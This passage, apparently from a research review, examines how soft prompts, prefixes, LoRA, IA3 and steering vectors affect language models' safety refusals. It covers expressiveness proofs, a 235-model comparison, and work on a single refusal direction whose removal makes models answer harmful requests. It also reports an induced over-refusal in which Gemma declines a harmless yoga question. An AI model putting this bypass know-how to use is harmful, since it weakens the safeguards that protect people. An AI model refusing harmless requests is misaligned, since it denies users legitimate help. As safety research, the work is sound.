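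new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × prefix value

a = e^p / (e^p + Σⱼ e^sⱼ)

where p is the prefix's score and the sum runs over the scores sⱼ of the real tokens. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive this formula and conclude that a prefix can only bias a layer's attention output. It pulls the output towards a fixed value and can't make the layer prefer "freezer" to "rice".

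The strength of the pull depends on the query. If a different query gave the prefix a score of −1 and the two words the same scores as before, a would be only about 0.04. So a prefix can have a large effect on some inputs and almost none on others. In this respect a single prefix vector resembles a rank-1 LoRA more than a steering vector.

With twenty prefix vectors, the output moves towards a mixture of twenty values. The proportions can change with the query, so in principle the bias can point anywhere in a twenty-dimensional subspace. But when Petrov and colleagues examined prefixes trained for LLaMA, the proportions stayed nearly constant across inputs, so the longer prefix still pushed in roughly one direction. They suspect that attracting attention and supplying a useful direction conflict during training, because in their setup the frozen matrices compute both the key and the value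 from the same trained vector.

The formula covers soft prompts too. Virtual tokens come first in the text, so in a left-to-right model they can attend only to each other, and their activations are the same whatever the user types. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this to prove, layer by layer, that every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, made of the keys and values that the frozen model computes for the virtual tokens. A written profile at the start of the text works the same way. The restriction only partly applies to LPM, because its virtual tokens change from one question to the next, so the direction of the bias can change too.

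### Why the attention pattern can still change

The ratio of 2.7 to 1 is certain to survive only in the first layer, where the activations of "rice" and "freezer" are the same with and without the prefix. The second layer receives activations that the prefix has already shifted. If v is the prefix value in the first layer, and tᵢ and tⱼ are that layer's original outputs at two positions, the second layer's score for the pair changes from tᵢᵀHtⱼ to

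(1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)aⱼ tᵢᵀHv + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ) vᵀHtⱼ + aᵢaⱼ vᵀHv

Here H combines the second layer's frozen query and key matrices, and it is the rule by which the layer compares two words. Petrov and colleagues leave out the feed-forward block to keep the calculation short. The first term is the old score, scaled down. The other terms are new and can change which word scores highest. Unlike fine-tuning, though, the prefix can't change H.

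Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that the fixed attention pattern is a property of shallow networks and doesn't explain how prefixes behave in modern language models. They compared attention in the final layer of Llama 2 7B before and after prefix-tuning, ignoring the prefix positions, and found that the pattern among the real words had clearly changed. They looked at only one example from each of two datasets. The finding also doesn't contradict the formula, since many earlier layers have altered the activations that the final layer receives. But it weakens the argument that prefixes fail at new tasks because they can't change attention patterns.

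Their other evidence bears on the capacity step, the claim that mechanisms with less capacity cause less drift. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to label the emotion in online comments, then measured how similar its activations on other questions were to the base model's, with 1 meaning the same structure. LoRA scored 0.998, a prefix of 32 vectors 0.824, and one of 64 vectors 0.796. But the 32-vector prefix got only 21% of the labels right, compared with 27% for LoRA. It therefore changed the activations more than LoRA did while learning the task less well, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the capacity step were true.

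This result comes from one layer of one small model. The similarity measure also subtracts the average activation before comparing, so a model whose activations had all shifted by the same vector would score perfectly. LoRA's 0.998 therefore doesn't rule out a large shift in a single direction. By the formula above, a prefix moves the activations even when the attention ratios stay the same, so the score may not approximate changes in attention as closely as Wang, Chen and colleagues assume.

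Another explanation for the weak results of prefix-tuning is that the prefix and the real text compete for attention. If the text about rice were ten times as long, with scores like those above, the prefix's share would fall from 0.67 to about 0.17. Conversely, a long prefix can take too much attention away from the question. The blunt user's soft prompt might therefore have a strong effect on a one-line request and a weak one on a long document, so testing it only on short requests could overstate its effect.

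### Examples that no soft prompt can fit

The fixed direction leads to a stronger result. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) constructs two training examples that a one-layer transformer can't fit with any soft prompt, however long. Each example has two tokens. The first tokens differ, but the second is the same in both examples, and the transformer has to produce a specified output at that second token.

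Both examples end in the same token, so its query is the same and the soft prompt pulls both attention outputs towards the same value. Without a soft prompt, the output might point east in the first example and north in the second, while the correct answers require it to point straight up in both. To cancel the eastward part in the first example, the soft prompt's value must point partly west, with no north or south part. To cancel the northward part in the second, it must point partly south, with no east or west part. No value can do both, and more virtual tokens don't help, because attention averages them into a single value for that query.

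The proof assumes that the query, key and value matrices have full rank, so they discard no direction, and that the feed-forward block can produce the required outputs. The vectors must also be wide enough for suitable directions to exist, given how many inputs the feed-forward block maps to the same output. If it never maps two inputs to the same output, a width of four is enough. "Fit" here means an exact match. In a test with vectors ten numbers wide, lengthening the soft prompt reduced the error only up to a certain length, while a rank-2 LoRA on the feed-forward block reduced it almost to zero.

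For deeper transformers, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove a limit only under the strong condition that no attention or feed-forward block enlarges the difference between two inputs. In that case, no soft prompt can make two different inputs give exactly the same output. Attention blocks meet this condition only if the virtual tokens in the soft prompt stay limited in size, but in LLaMA the soft prompt grew steadily during training. The result also has little bearing on refusals, since a model can refuse two requests in the same words without having identical activations for both.

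The same paper proves that a single frozen transformer can approximate a whole class of functions, given the right soft prompt for each. The class contains every function that changes no faster than a chosen limit (a Lipschitz constant), and such a transformer exists for any choice of limit and accuracy. The proof divides inputs and outputs into a grid. With ten grid values for a single input number and ten for a single output number, there are 10^10 possible functions, so a ten-digit number can identify any of them. The soft prompt serves as that number, and the transformer's frozen weights contain everything needed to compute the function it identifies.

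The two results are compatible because they concern different transformers. The universality proof uses a transformer designed for the purpose, with as many layers as it needs. The impossibility proof shows that some examples make a given single layer fail.

Later results require less of the transformer. Petrov and his co-authors followed their paper on limits with *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024). The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reports that one attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function, but cautions that this doesn't guarantee training would find the prefix.

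*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) goes further by using a single attention layer with random, untrained weights. The soft prompt works like a table of examples. Each virtual token's key marks a location and its value holds the answer there, so the layer returns an average of the answers stored near the query. With enough entries, the layer can approximate any reasonably smooth function. It would still fail on the two examples from Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, because both produce the same query and therefore get the same output.

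A table of this kind puts nearly all the information in the soft prompt, and real soft prompts are much too short for that. Petrov and colleagues still found that virtual tokens can make an actual model produce more continuations than ordinary tokens can. Trying each of LLaMA's 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt gave 24,426 different continuations. Varying one virtual token instead gave 46,812 continuations of ten tokens each, and the search was not exhaustive.

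### Selecting a skill and learning one

In practice, a soft prompt is mostly limited to using what the model already computes. Petrov and colleagues tested this with tiny transformers that manipulate lists of digits. They trained the first, which had one layer and one attention head, to sort digits in ascending order, and then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, and a one-vector prefix got 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't make its only attention layer attend to the largest first instead.

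The second network was trained on four tasks at once: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit and adding two. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the network did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one of the tasks raised that task's accuracy to between 90% and 98% and reduced the others to almost zero. The prefix's bias could therefore select descending sorting in this network, although it couldn't teach that task to the first network.

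Petrov and colleagues suggest that the attention layer prepares all four solutions at once, in different directions of its output, and that the feed-forward block then selects one. The prefix would only have to push the activations towards one solution. Their plots are consistent with this. The activations don't predict which task the network will perform without a prefix, but adding one makes them form a separate cluster for each task.

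A prefix can also combine skills. A deeper network trained on the same four tasks had never sorted a list and then added one, but it did so with 93% accuracy when given a ten-vector prefix. Even with a prefix, it scored only 1% at replacing each digit with the number of times that digit occurs, apparently because no earlier task had required counting. In a four-layer network, a rank-1 LoRA reached 92% on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%.

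That comparison is the clearest evidence that equal size doesn't mean equal capacity, though it comes from toy networks. A large language model has been trained on so many tasks that it's hard to say which would be new to it. Petrov and colleagues accordingly changed their description of soft prompts and prefixes from "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning in the first version of their paper to "potentially" less expressive in the revised version.

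*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) finds a similar limit in a network that predicts coin flips. The network was trained on coins with every possible bias, then adapted to a world with only two kinds of coin. Soft prompts improved its predictions but couldn't make them optimal. A likely reason is that virtual tokens act like flips the network has already seen. Past flips can be evidence that the coin has roughly a certain bias, but no series of flips implies that the bias must be one of two separate values. Changing the weights can alter how the network learns from flips.

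### Why these limits do not protect refusals

The theorems and experiments show limits on what a soft prompt can teach a model, but a safety-trained model can often answer a harmful request without learning anything new. In those cases, it is more like the network with four skills than the one that could only sort in ascending order, and the soft prompt only has to change which response the model selects.

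Petrov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own theory. They write that prompting and prefix-tuning "cannot steer the model towards new adversarial behaviors". They infer that current training masks undesirable skills without removing them, because adversarial prompts still get safety-trained models to give harmful answers. This inference is a little weaker because the attacks they cite, by Zou and colleagues, add text after the request, and Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that the limits they derived may not hold for text placed there.

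The four-skill network is an imperfect comparison because it had no bias toward any of its tasks, while a safety-trained model is strongly biased toward refusing harmful requests. The prefix raised the chance of the chosen task from about 25% to 95%, which multiplies the odds by 57. The same factor would raise the chance of a harmful answer from 1% to about 37%. This calculation is only illustrative, since a prefix may not shift a large model's refusals by the same factor, but it suggests that a strong bias toward refusing might not be enough to prevent harmful answers.

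The proofs that a suitable soft prompt exists don't show that personalization, such as training on somebody's blunt messages, would find it. That has to be tested by measuring harmful-answer rates, as Taraghi and colleagues did for prompt tuning.

The limits could still help where a model really lacks a dangerous skill. If the developer left the relevant material out of the training data, a user's soft prompt probably couldn't supply the skill, while a LoRA trained on that material might teach it. A soft prompt also can't erase the model's ability to refuse, though it can stop the model from refusing.

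## A comparison of four small methods across 235 models

If a smaller mechanism limits how far a model can move, then training the smallest mechanisms on harmless data should reduce safety the least. Taraghi and colleagues ran the most direct available test of this prediction. They used four small methods to train four base models on the same harmless conversations, then measured how often the resulting models gave harmful answers. They first posted the paper in November 2025, and a later revision added a test of capacity and a second judge.

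### How the comparison worked

The base models were the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. LoRA and IA3, which Taraghi and colleagues call adapters, act inside the model's layers. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning add virtual tokens to the model's input.

Prompt-Tuning trains the virtual tokens directly, while P-Tuning trains a small network that generates them. This network gets no information about the user or the question, so its output never changes after training, and an operator could keep the output and discard the network. A Prompt-Tuning model and a P-Tuning model with 20 virtual tokens each therefore have the same capacity when they answer, and differ only in how training produced those tokens.

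Taraghi and colleagues drew about 20,800 training examples each from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated with ChatGPT, and UltraFeedback, which pairs preferred answers with rejected ones. Some runs trained the model to imitate the good answers. Others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. Each run went through the data either once or five times, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.00002 or 0.001.

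Three repeats of each combination produced 264 models. Ten failed when generating text, and Taraghi and colleagues removed another 19 because their conversational quality had collapsed, leaving 235.

Each model then received the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set, 30 from each of 11 categories such as malware, fraud and child abuse. Llama Guard 2, a model trained for this task, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The safety score is the percentage of answers classified as safe.

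### Adapters kept more safety than soft prompts

Across all 235 models, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points, equal to eight or nine more harmful answers out of 330. The change was not statistically significant, but the average combines gains from some methods with losses from others.

IA3 raised safety significantly, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning lowered it significantly. LoRA's gain was not quite significant (p = 0.059). In direct comparisons, IA3 beat both prompt-based methods. LoRA beat P-Tuning, but its advantage over Prompt-Tuning was not significant. IA3's results also varied the least, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points compared with 10.9 for P-Tuning.

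The change in safety also depended on the base model. Llama 3 started with a safety score of 93.9 and barely changed under any method. Gemma started at 92.1 and was the only model with a significant average decline. Qwen started at 83.9 and improved slightly on average. Mistral started at 55.2, and its results varied most, often rising with the adapters and falling sharply with P-Tuning. As a possible explanation for Gemma's decline, Taraghi and colleagues cite earlier work that located the neurons most involved in its safety in the first and last layers, where they may be easier to disrupt.

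Learning rate, dataset and number of passes had no significant effect on overall safety. DPO gave steadier results than imitation, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points compared with 9.9, though the averages were close. Imitation's wider spread could matter for per-user LoRAs like those in OPPU, which learn by imitation.

A good average can also hide a serious loss in one category. Safety in the child abuse category fell significantly under all four methods, including both adapters. The average drop was 4.9 points, or one or two requests out of 30. Safety fell most in the fraud category, by 7.4 points, and rose by 1.9 points in the malware category.

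Taraghi and colleagues also trained 96 models on coding tasks. The change in these models' overall safety was statistically significant, while the average change across the 235 models was not. The coding models' safety did not differ significantly from that of matching models trained on conversations, so the shifts aren't limited to chat data.

### Changing the capacity of each method

The main comparison used one size for each method, rank 4 for LoRA and 20 virtual tokens for the soft prompts. To test whether size mattered, Taraghi and colleagues trained another 84 models with different settings. They trained all of these to imitate UltraFeedback answers for five passes at the lower learning rate.

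The table gives the average change from the base models in percentage points. Reading accuracy comes from BBQ-Lite, a multiple-choice test for social bias. In one question, a boy and a girl stay after a maths class that the girl found too easy, and the model must say who is bad at maths. The reading accuracy column covers only questions whose text contains the answer, so it mostly measures whether the model can still read.

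| Method | Setting | Safety | Reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | rank 4 | +4.9 | +0.2 |
| LoRA | rank 8 | +6.1 | −7.3 |
| LoRA | rank 16 | +7.1 | −8.1 |
| IA3 | query, value and down projections | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompt-Tuning | 20 tokens | −6.3 | −12.5 |
| Prompt-Tuning | 50 tokens | −8.2 | −13.5 |
| Prompt-Tuning | 100 tokens | −13.2 | −24.3 |
| P-Tuning | 20 tokens | −15.3 | −9.6 |
| P-Tuning | 50 tokens | +2.3 | −19.3 |
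| P-Tuning | 100 tokens | +2.6 | −18.1 |

The methods' order by size doesn't match their order by safety. A soft prompt of 100 tokens has fewer trainable parameters than IA3, and IA3 has fewer than the smallest LoRA here, yet LoRA was the safest. A developer who chose 20 virtual tokens because they can change the model so little would have ended up with one of the less safe models in the table.

The effect of size differed by method. Average safety rose with LoRA's rank and fell with the length of the soft prompt in Prompt-Tuning. P-Tuning produced the largest loss in the table with 20 tokens but a small gain with 50. At 20 tokens, the two prompt-based methods have equal capacity but differ by 9 points in safety, so capacity can't explain that gap.

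These trends are weak evidence, because no difference between two sizes of the same method was significant in the paired tests, and none could have been with only four base models. All four would move in the same direction by chance one time in eight, which is too often for the usual 5% threshold. A broader test compares all three sizes at once and can reach significance if the sizes fall in nearly the same order across the base models. It never did for safety, so the average trends can't have held in all four base models.

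The steady decline in safety as Prompt-Tuning's soft prompts get longer may also be partly an artefact of which models were averaged. When Taraghi and colleagues compared judges, they scored all twelve 20-token models, and Llama Guard 2 marked 28.8% of the answers as unsafe. The base models averaged 18.7%, so safety had fallen by about 10 points. The table lists a fall of 6.3 points because its 20-token average excludes models whose conversation had collapsed. Taraghi and colleagues don't mention excluding any models at 50 or 100 tokens. If they kept them all, the comparable changes at 20, 50 and 100 tokens are about −10, −8 and −13 points, and the 50-token soft prompt did slightly better than the 20-token one.

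Taraghi and colleagues did not directly measure drift on harmless questions, but reading accuracy gives a rough idea of it. IA3 left accuracy unchanged, LoRA lowered it by up to 8 points, and the soft prompts lowered it by 10 to 24. The smaller mechanisms apparently disturbed harmless answers more, which counts against using the capacity step as a rule for choosing between methods.

Within Prompt-Tuning, though, all four base models lost more reading accuracy as the soft prompt got longer, and here the broader test was significant. Capacity may therefore predict drift better when a developer is choosing the size of one mechanism than when comparing different mechanisms.

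Reading losses don't predict safety losses either. LoRA at rank 16 and P-Tuning at 20 tokens lowered reading accuracy by similar amounts (8.1 and 9.6 points), but their safety changes were 22 points apart. Accuracy is a crude measure of drift, because a model can change its wording or tone without getting any more questions wrong.

### Why did the soft prompts do worse?

Taraghi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from where each method acts. They argue that adapters leave the model's original weights, and the safety training in them, largely untouched. Prompt-based methods change the input and the path of the activations, which could bypass that training.

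The part about weights doesn't distinguish the methods, because all four freeze the original weights and the adapters also alter the activations. The part about the input is more plausible, though acting on the input can't be enough by itself to cause the loss of safety. Safety training uses requests written in real words, so a request that follows vectors matching no words may be unfamiliar enough to weaken the refusal. But P-Tuning with 50 or 100 tokens also puts such vectors in front of the request, and its models were on average slightly safer than the base models.

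The soft prompts in this experiment started from random vectors, which can disturb the model before any training. A model with LoRA added starts out behaving exactly like the base model, and so does one with IA3 if the multipliers start at 1. More random vectors would disturb the model more, and small training steps might never repair the damage. Taraghi and colleagues list other starting values as something to test. A simple control would be to measure safety with an untrained random soft prompt. If much of the safety loss were already present, soft prompts that start from real words, like some of those in Lester and colleagues' work, might be considerably safer.

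Mistral started with a low score and could gain up to 45 points, while Llama 3 could gain at most 6. LoRA's average gain of 4.9 points at rank 4 adds up to about 20 points across the four models. Most of that probably came from Mistral, because Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen generally changed little with adapters. For a developer who starts with a well-trained model, "no worse" is a fairer description of LoRA's result than "safer".

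Other work gives mixed support to the idea that weaker models have more to gain. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained LoRAs on harmless tasks and tested the models with 1,840 harmful requests. After training on school maths, the harmful-answer rate fell from 27% to 8% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and rose from 5% to 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. But in *SaLoRA* (2025), which presents a version of LoRA meant to preserve safety, ordinary LoRA weakened the safety training of every model tested, including one that started with a harmful-answer rate of 47.8%.

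The soft prompts may simply have damaged the models' general ability, including their ability to refuse. In Taraghi and colleagues' results, safety and conversational quality tended to rise and fall together, and IA3 beat both prompt-based methods on quality too. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the P-Tuning results at 50 and 100 tokens, where the models lost nearly 20 points of reading accuracy without becoming less safe.

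A damaged model can also look unsafe when it is only incoherent. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, it began answering harmful requests with single letters, which give no usable help. Llama Guard 3, the successor to Taraghi and colleagues' judge, still marked many of these replies as unsafe, and the measured harmful-answer rate rose from 27% to 49%.

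### What the second judge found

Taraghi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge 19,800 of the same answers, from five of the settings. They told it to count an answer as safe if it gave no actionable help, so incoherent text should count as safe.

| Setting | Unsafe, GPT-4.1 | Unsafe, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| IA3 | 21.1% | 17.8% |
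| Prompt-Tuning, 20 tokens | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| P-Tuning, 20 tokens | 32.5% | 34.1% |

The two judges ranked the settings in the same order and agreed on 86% to 93% of individual answers. The gap between Prompt-Tuning and rank-4 LoRA shrank only from 15.0 to 12.7 points, so incoherent answers that Llama Guard 2 misclassified as harmful probably don't explain most of it.

The check is less helpful on whether the adapters improved on the base models, because GPT-4.1 did not judge the base models' answers. It was slightly stricter than Llama Guard 2 on the adapters' answers, and IA3's average gain in this setting was only 1 point. The claim that adapters raised safety therefore depends on Llama Guard 2, although both judges' ratings show that adapters did better than soft prompts. GPT-4.1 also judged only the 20-token soft prompts, so it did not check P-Tuning's recovery at 50 and 100 tokens.

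### Other experiments found that LoRA weakens safety

No replication of the four-method comparison has been found, but several experiments with LoRA alone gave much worse results. In *HyperSafe* (2026), a paper on restoring safety after fine-tuning, LoRA raised the average harmful-answer rate from 1–5% to 19–31%. In *SaLoRA*, safety fell even when the training data contained nothing harmful, and two variants of LoRA did no better.

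The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) deliberately uses LoRA training to cause a large loss of safety. It trains for one pass through Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, at a learning rate of 0.0002. That is ten times the rate Taraghi and colleagues used for their capacity results, so their LoRAs may have had too little training to do much damage. Using the same learning rate for a LoRA and a soft prompt also doesn't train them equally, because a step of a given size affects the model differently in each.

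However, Taraghi and colleagues also trained models at 0.001, five times the rate in that recipe, and found no significant difference in safety between the two rates. Their comparison pools all four methods, though, so a loss with LoRA could cancel out a gain with another method. It also leaves out the models that failed outright, which came mainly from high learning rates or particular combinations of method and dataset. Even at the lower rate, the rank-8 and rank-16 LoRAs in the capacity test changed the model enough to lose 7 to 8 points of reading accuracy.

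The choice of harmful requests can reverse the result. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on school maths, it was safer than the base model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another, according to the same judge. They also found that safety usually got worse during the first two passes through the data and then recovered, so stopping early could make the same LoRA look more harmful. The evidence supports the claim that LoRA preserved more safety than soft prompts under Taraghi and colleagues' conditions, but not a general claim that LoRA preserves safety.

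Every model in the experiment learned from about 20,800 examples in a shared dataset, whereas a personalized model learns from one person's history, which is usually much smaller and more repetitive. Less training might preserve more of the model's refusals, but a narrow history might also push the model further in one direction. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

The comparison also leaves out steering and prefix-tuning, which a developer might choose, and has no full fine-tuning baseline. *Safe LoRA* (2024) cites earlier findings that both full fine-tuning and prefix-tuning reduce safety, so neither is an obvious way to avoid that loss, but nobody has yet tested them in the same way as these four methods. All four base models date from 2024 and have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The results varied so much even among these four that they are a poor guide to how much safety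 a newer or larger model would lose.

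## The direction that controls refusal

In Taraghi and colleagues' comparison, the smallest mechanisms did not reduce safety the least. Research on how models refuse suggests one reason. In many open models, refusing a harmful request depends heavily on a single direction in the activations, and a mechanism of any size can either change the activations along that direction or not.

### A difference of two averages

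Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded its activations just before it would begin to answer. They then took a difference of means:

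r = average activation over harmful instructions − average activation over harmless instructions

The blunt user's steering vector was the same kind of difference, but between curt and chatty answers. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one instruction, such as whether it concerns malware or fraud, and leaves the difference between the two groups. The calculation gives a different r at each layer and position, so Arditi and colleagues used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose one r for each model.

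The researchers tested the chosen direction on 100 new harmful instructions and 100 harmless ones. Removing the direction from the models' activations made them answer many harmful instructions they had refused before, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to give three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

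Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, because removing it stops most refusals and adding it is enough to cause one. Neither result shows that it is the only direction involved.

They measured the effect on a separate set of 159 harmful requests. The table shows how often six of the models gave harmful answers. The first two columns of results use each model's default system prompt.

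| Model | Unchanged | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

With its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, Llama 2 still refused most harmful requests, so "necessary" is too strong a word for the direction's role in that setting. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording of the guidelines doesn't fully explain the difference between the two families.

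The change had little effect on the models' other abilities. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, confirm one exception. Removing the direction lowered seven newer models' scores by 3 to 8 points on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. So a model can lose most of its refusals and still behave almost normally on ordinary requests. This refutes the drift step as a general law, although Arditi and colleagues searched for this change, and personalization would have to arrive at it by accident.

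### Refusal as a score

A simple model shows what such an accident would require. Let h be the activation for a request, and let w be a vector of length 1 along the refusal direction. The score w·h, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, measures how far h extends along w. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above 0. Now a personalization mechanism adds a times v, where v also has length 1 and a is the length of the addition:

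w·(h + av) = w·h + a(w·v)

The score shifts by a(w·v), and because both vectors have length 1, w·v is the cosine of the angle between them.

Suppose a harmful request scores 3, so the model refuses it. Adding a vector for blunt answers, with length 20 and a cosine of −0.2 with w, changes the score by 20 × −0.2 = −4. The score is now −1, so the model answers. This happens even though the vector is almost perpendicular to w and most of its effect may be the bluntness the user wanted.

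A vector unrelated to refusal would usually shift the score much less. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between a random vector and w is 1/√4,096, or 1/64, so a random vector of length 20 would typically shift the score by about 0.3, up or down.

| Added vector | Length | Cosine with w | Shift | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly against w | 4 | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Partly against w | 20 | −0.2 | −4 | −1 |
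| Random | 20 | ±1/64 | ±0.3 | 2.7 or 3.3 |
| Random, ten times as long | 200 | ±1/64 | ±3.1 | −0.1 or 6.1 |

All four vectors have 4,096 parameters, so their results differ only because of their lengths and orientations. Even a LoRA with two million trained parameters leaves the score unchanged if everything it adds to this activation is perpendicular to w.

This model also explains why adding r makes a language model refuse harmless requests. Adding r moves the average harmless activation exactly to the original average harmful activation, so it gets the same score.

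A fixed vector shifts every request's score by the same amount, so the requests closest to the threshold change first. After a shift of −4, the model answers the request that scored 3 but still refuses one that scored 6. A question about rice that scored −5 moves to −9, and the model answers it either way, so a developer who counts refusals only on ordinary questions would see no change.

Some evidence from steering supports this picture. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that, in six models, changes in the harmful-answer rate correlate with a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction, and that removing the overlap reduces the effect. But *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes that removing it does not fully restore safety, so something besides w·v must also affect safety.

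### Random vectors do more than the estimate allows

By the estimate above, a random vector of length 20 should almost never make the model answer the request that scored 3, because it would need a cosine below −0.15, nearly ten times the typical size. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,000 random vectors per model on 100 harmful requests, all of which the unmodified models refused. With vectors three quarters as long as the average activation, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time. With vectors half as long as the average activation, Qwen2.5 7B did so 3.8% of the time.

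Llama could still answer questions coherently. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so those it marked unsafe were coherent, and Llama's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than 1%.

These vectors are long, but the score model still doesn't easily explain the result. Three quarters of an activation's length times 1/64 is about 1% of that length, so a typical random vector could unlock only requests that were already within that distance of the threshold.

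The pattern of failures is a bigger problem for the single-score model. If one score decided everything, any vector that unlocked a high-scoring request would also unlock all the lower-scoring ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with vectors for recognizable concepts, taken from a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that breaks an activation into a few features, many of which people can interpret). The most harmful of these vectors unlocked only 35 of the 100 requests, and a vector that worked on one category of harm usually failed on others. Vectors that worked on well-defended categories were slightly more likely to work on weakly defended ones, but this ordering was much weaker than the single-score model predicts. The harmful vectors also had cosines close to zero with a known refusal direction.

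Korznikov and colleagues think that steering interferes with how the middle layers form the decision to refuse. This is plausible because the score model describes only one layer, and later layers are nonlinear. A vector perpendicular to w at one layer can therefore still change what a later layer computes. Overlap with the refusal direction is a warning sign, but a vector without overlap can still affect refusal, especially if it is long.

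The figure of 1/64 also assumes that a vector is equally likely to point in any direction in the 4,096-dimensional space. Steering vectors usually come from the model's own activations, which are much less evenly spread. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses the participation ratio to measure how many dimensions four models' activations effectively use just before the models begin to reply. The ratio equals 15 when the variation is spread evenly over 15 directions. It ranged from 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B to 14.7 in OLMo-3 7B.

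If w and a user's vector pointed in random directions in the same 15-dimensional space, their typical cosine would be 1/√15, or about 0.26. For a user's vector of length 20, the shift would typically be about 5 instead of 0.3, and about 29% of such vectors would stop the model from refusing the request in the example.

This is probably too pessimistic for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson also found that OLMo's refusal direction lies where its activations vary least, so vectors computed from ordinary differences may tend to miss it. The cosine between OLMo's refusal direction and its direction for moral judgments was only 0.10, well within the range expected by chance in such a narrow space. But a developer still has to measure the overlap for a vector computed from activations, because it may be larger than 1/64.

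### Eleven ways to refuse

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, but models also decline requests that lack necessary information, that they can't fulfill, or that treat them as people. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of several kinds of harmful request and of harmless requests that look harmful.

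The directions were clearly different. Their pairwise cosines were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet they had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations. In Gemma 2 9B, all 11 raised refusals from 50% to at least 92%, on harmful and harmless requests alike. The wording of the refusals differed, however. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human, while the direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

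The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, since any push strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything will have much the same effect as any other. The direction for incomplete questions was an exception, leaving Qwen 7B's refusal rate on harmful requests unchanged at 50%. Still, Joad and colleagues report much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals at weaker settings.

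Under the score model, different directions would have the same effect if they share a component. Suppose each direction has a cosine of 0.7 with w and nothing else in common with the others. Any two of them then have a cosine of 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.5, which is in the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Adding any one of them raises the score by 70% of that vector's length, and the rest of the vector can affect the wording. This also fits their sparse autoencoder analysis, in which a small core of features appeared in all kinds of refusal and many others appeared in only one or a few.

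Removing directions gave less uniform results. With the direction for harmful requests removed, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the time on four kinds of request unrelated to safety, so part of refusal lies outside that direction. It is less clear how well the direction accounts for safety refusals. Joad and colleagues write that refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but on their pooled test set, removing this direction stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of request together stopped 70% to 87%.

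Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at two kinds of refusal, "I don't know" and "I won't help with that", in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something the model couldn't know, one asked for something it shouldn't provide, and two were answerable versions of these. Matching the prompts makes it less likely that a difference in topic is mistaken for a difference in refusal.

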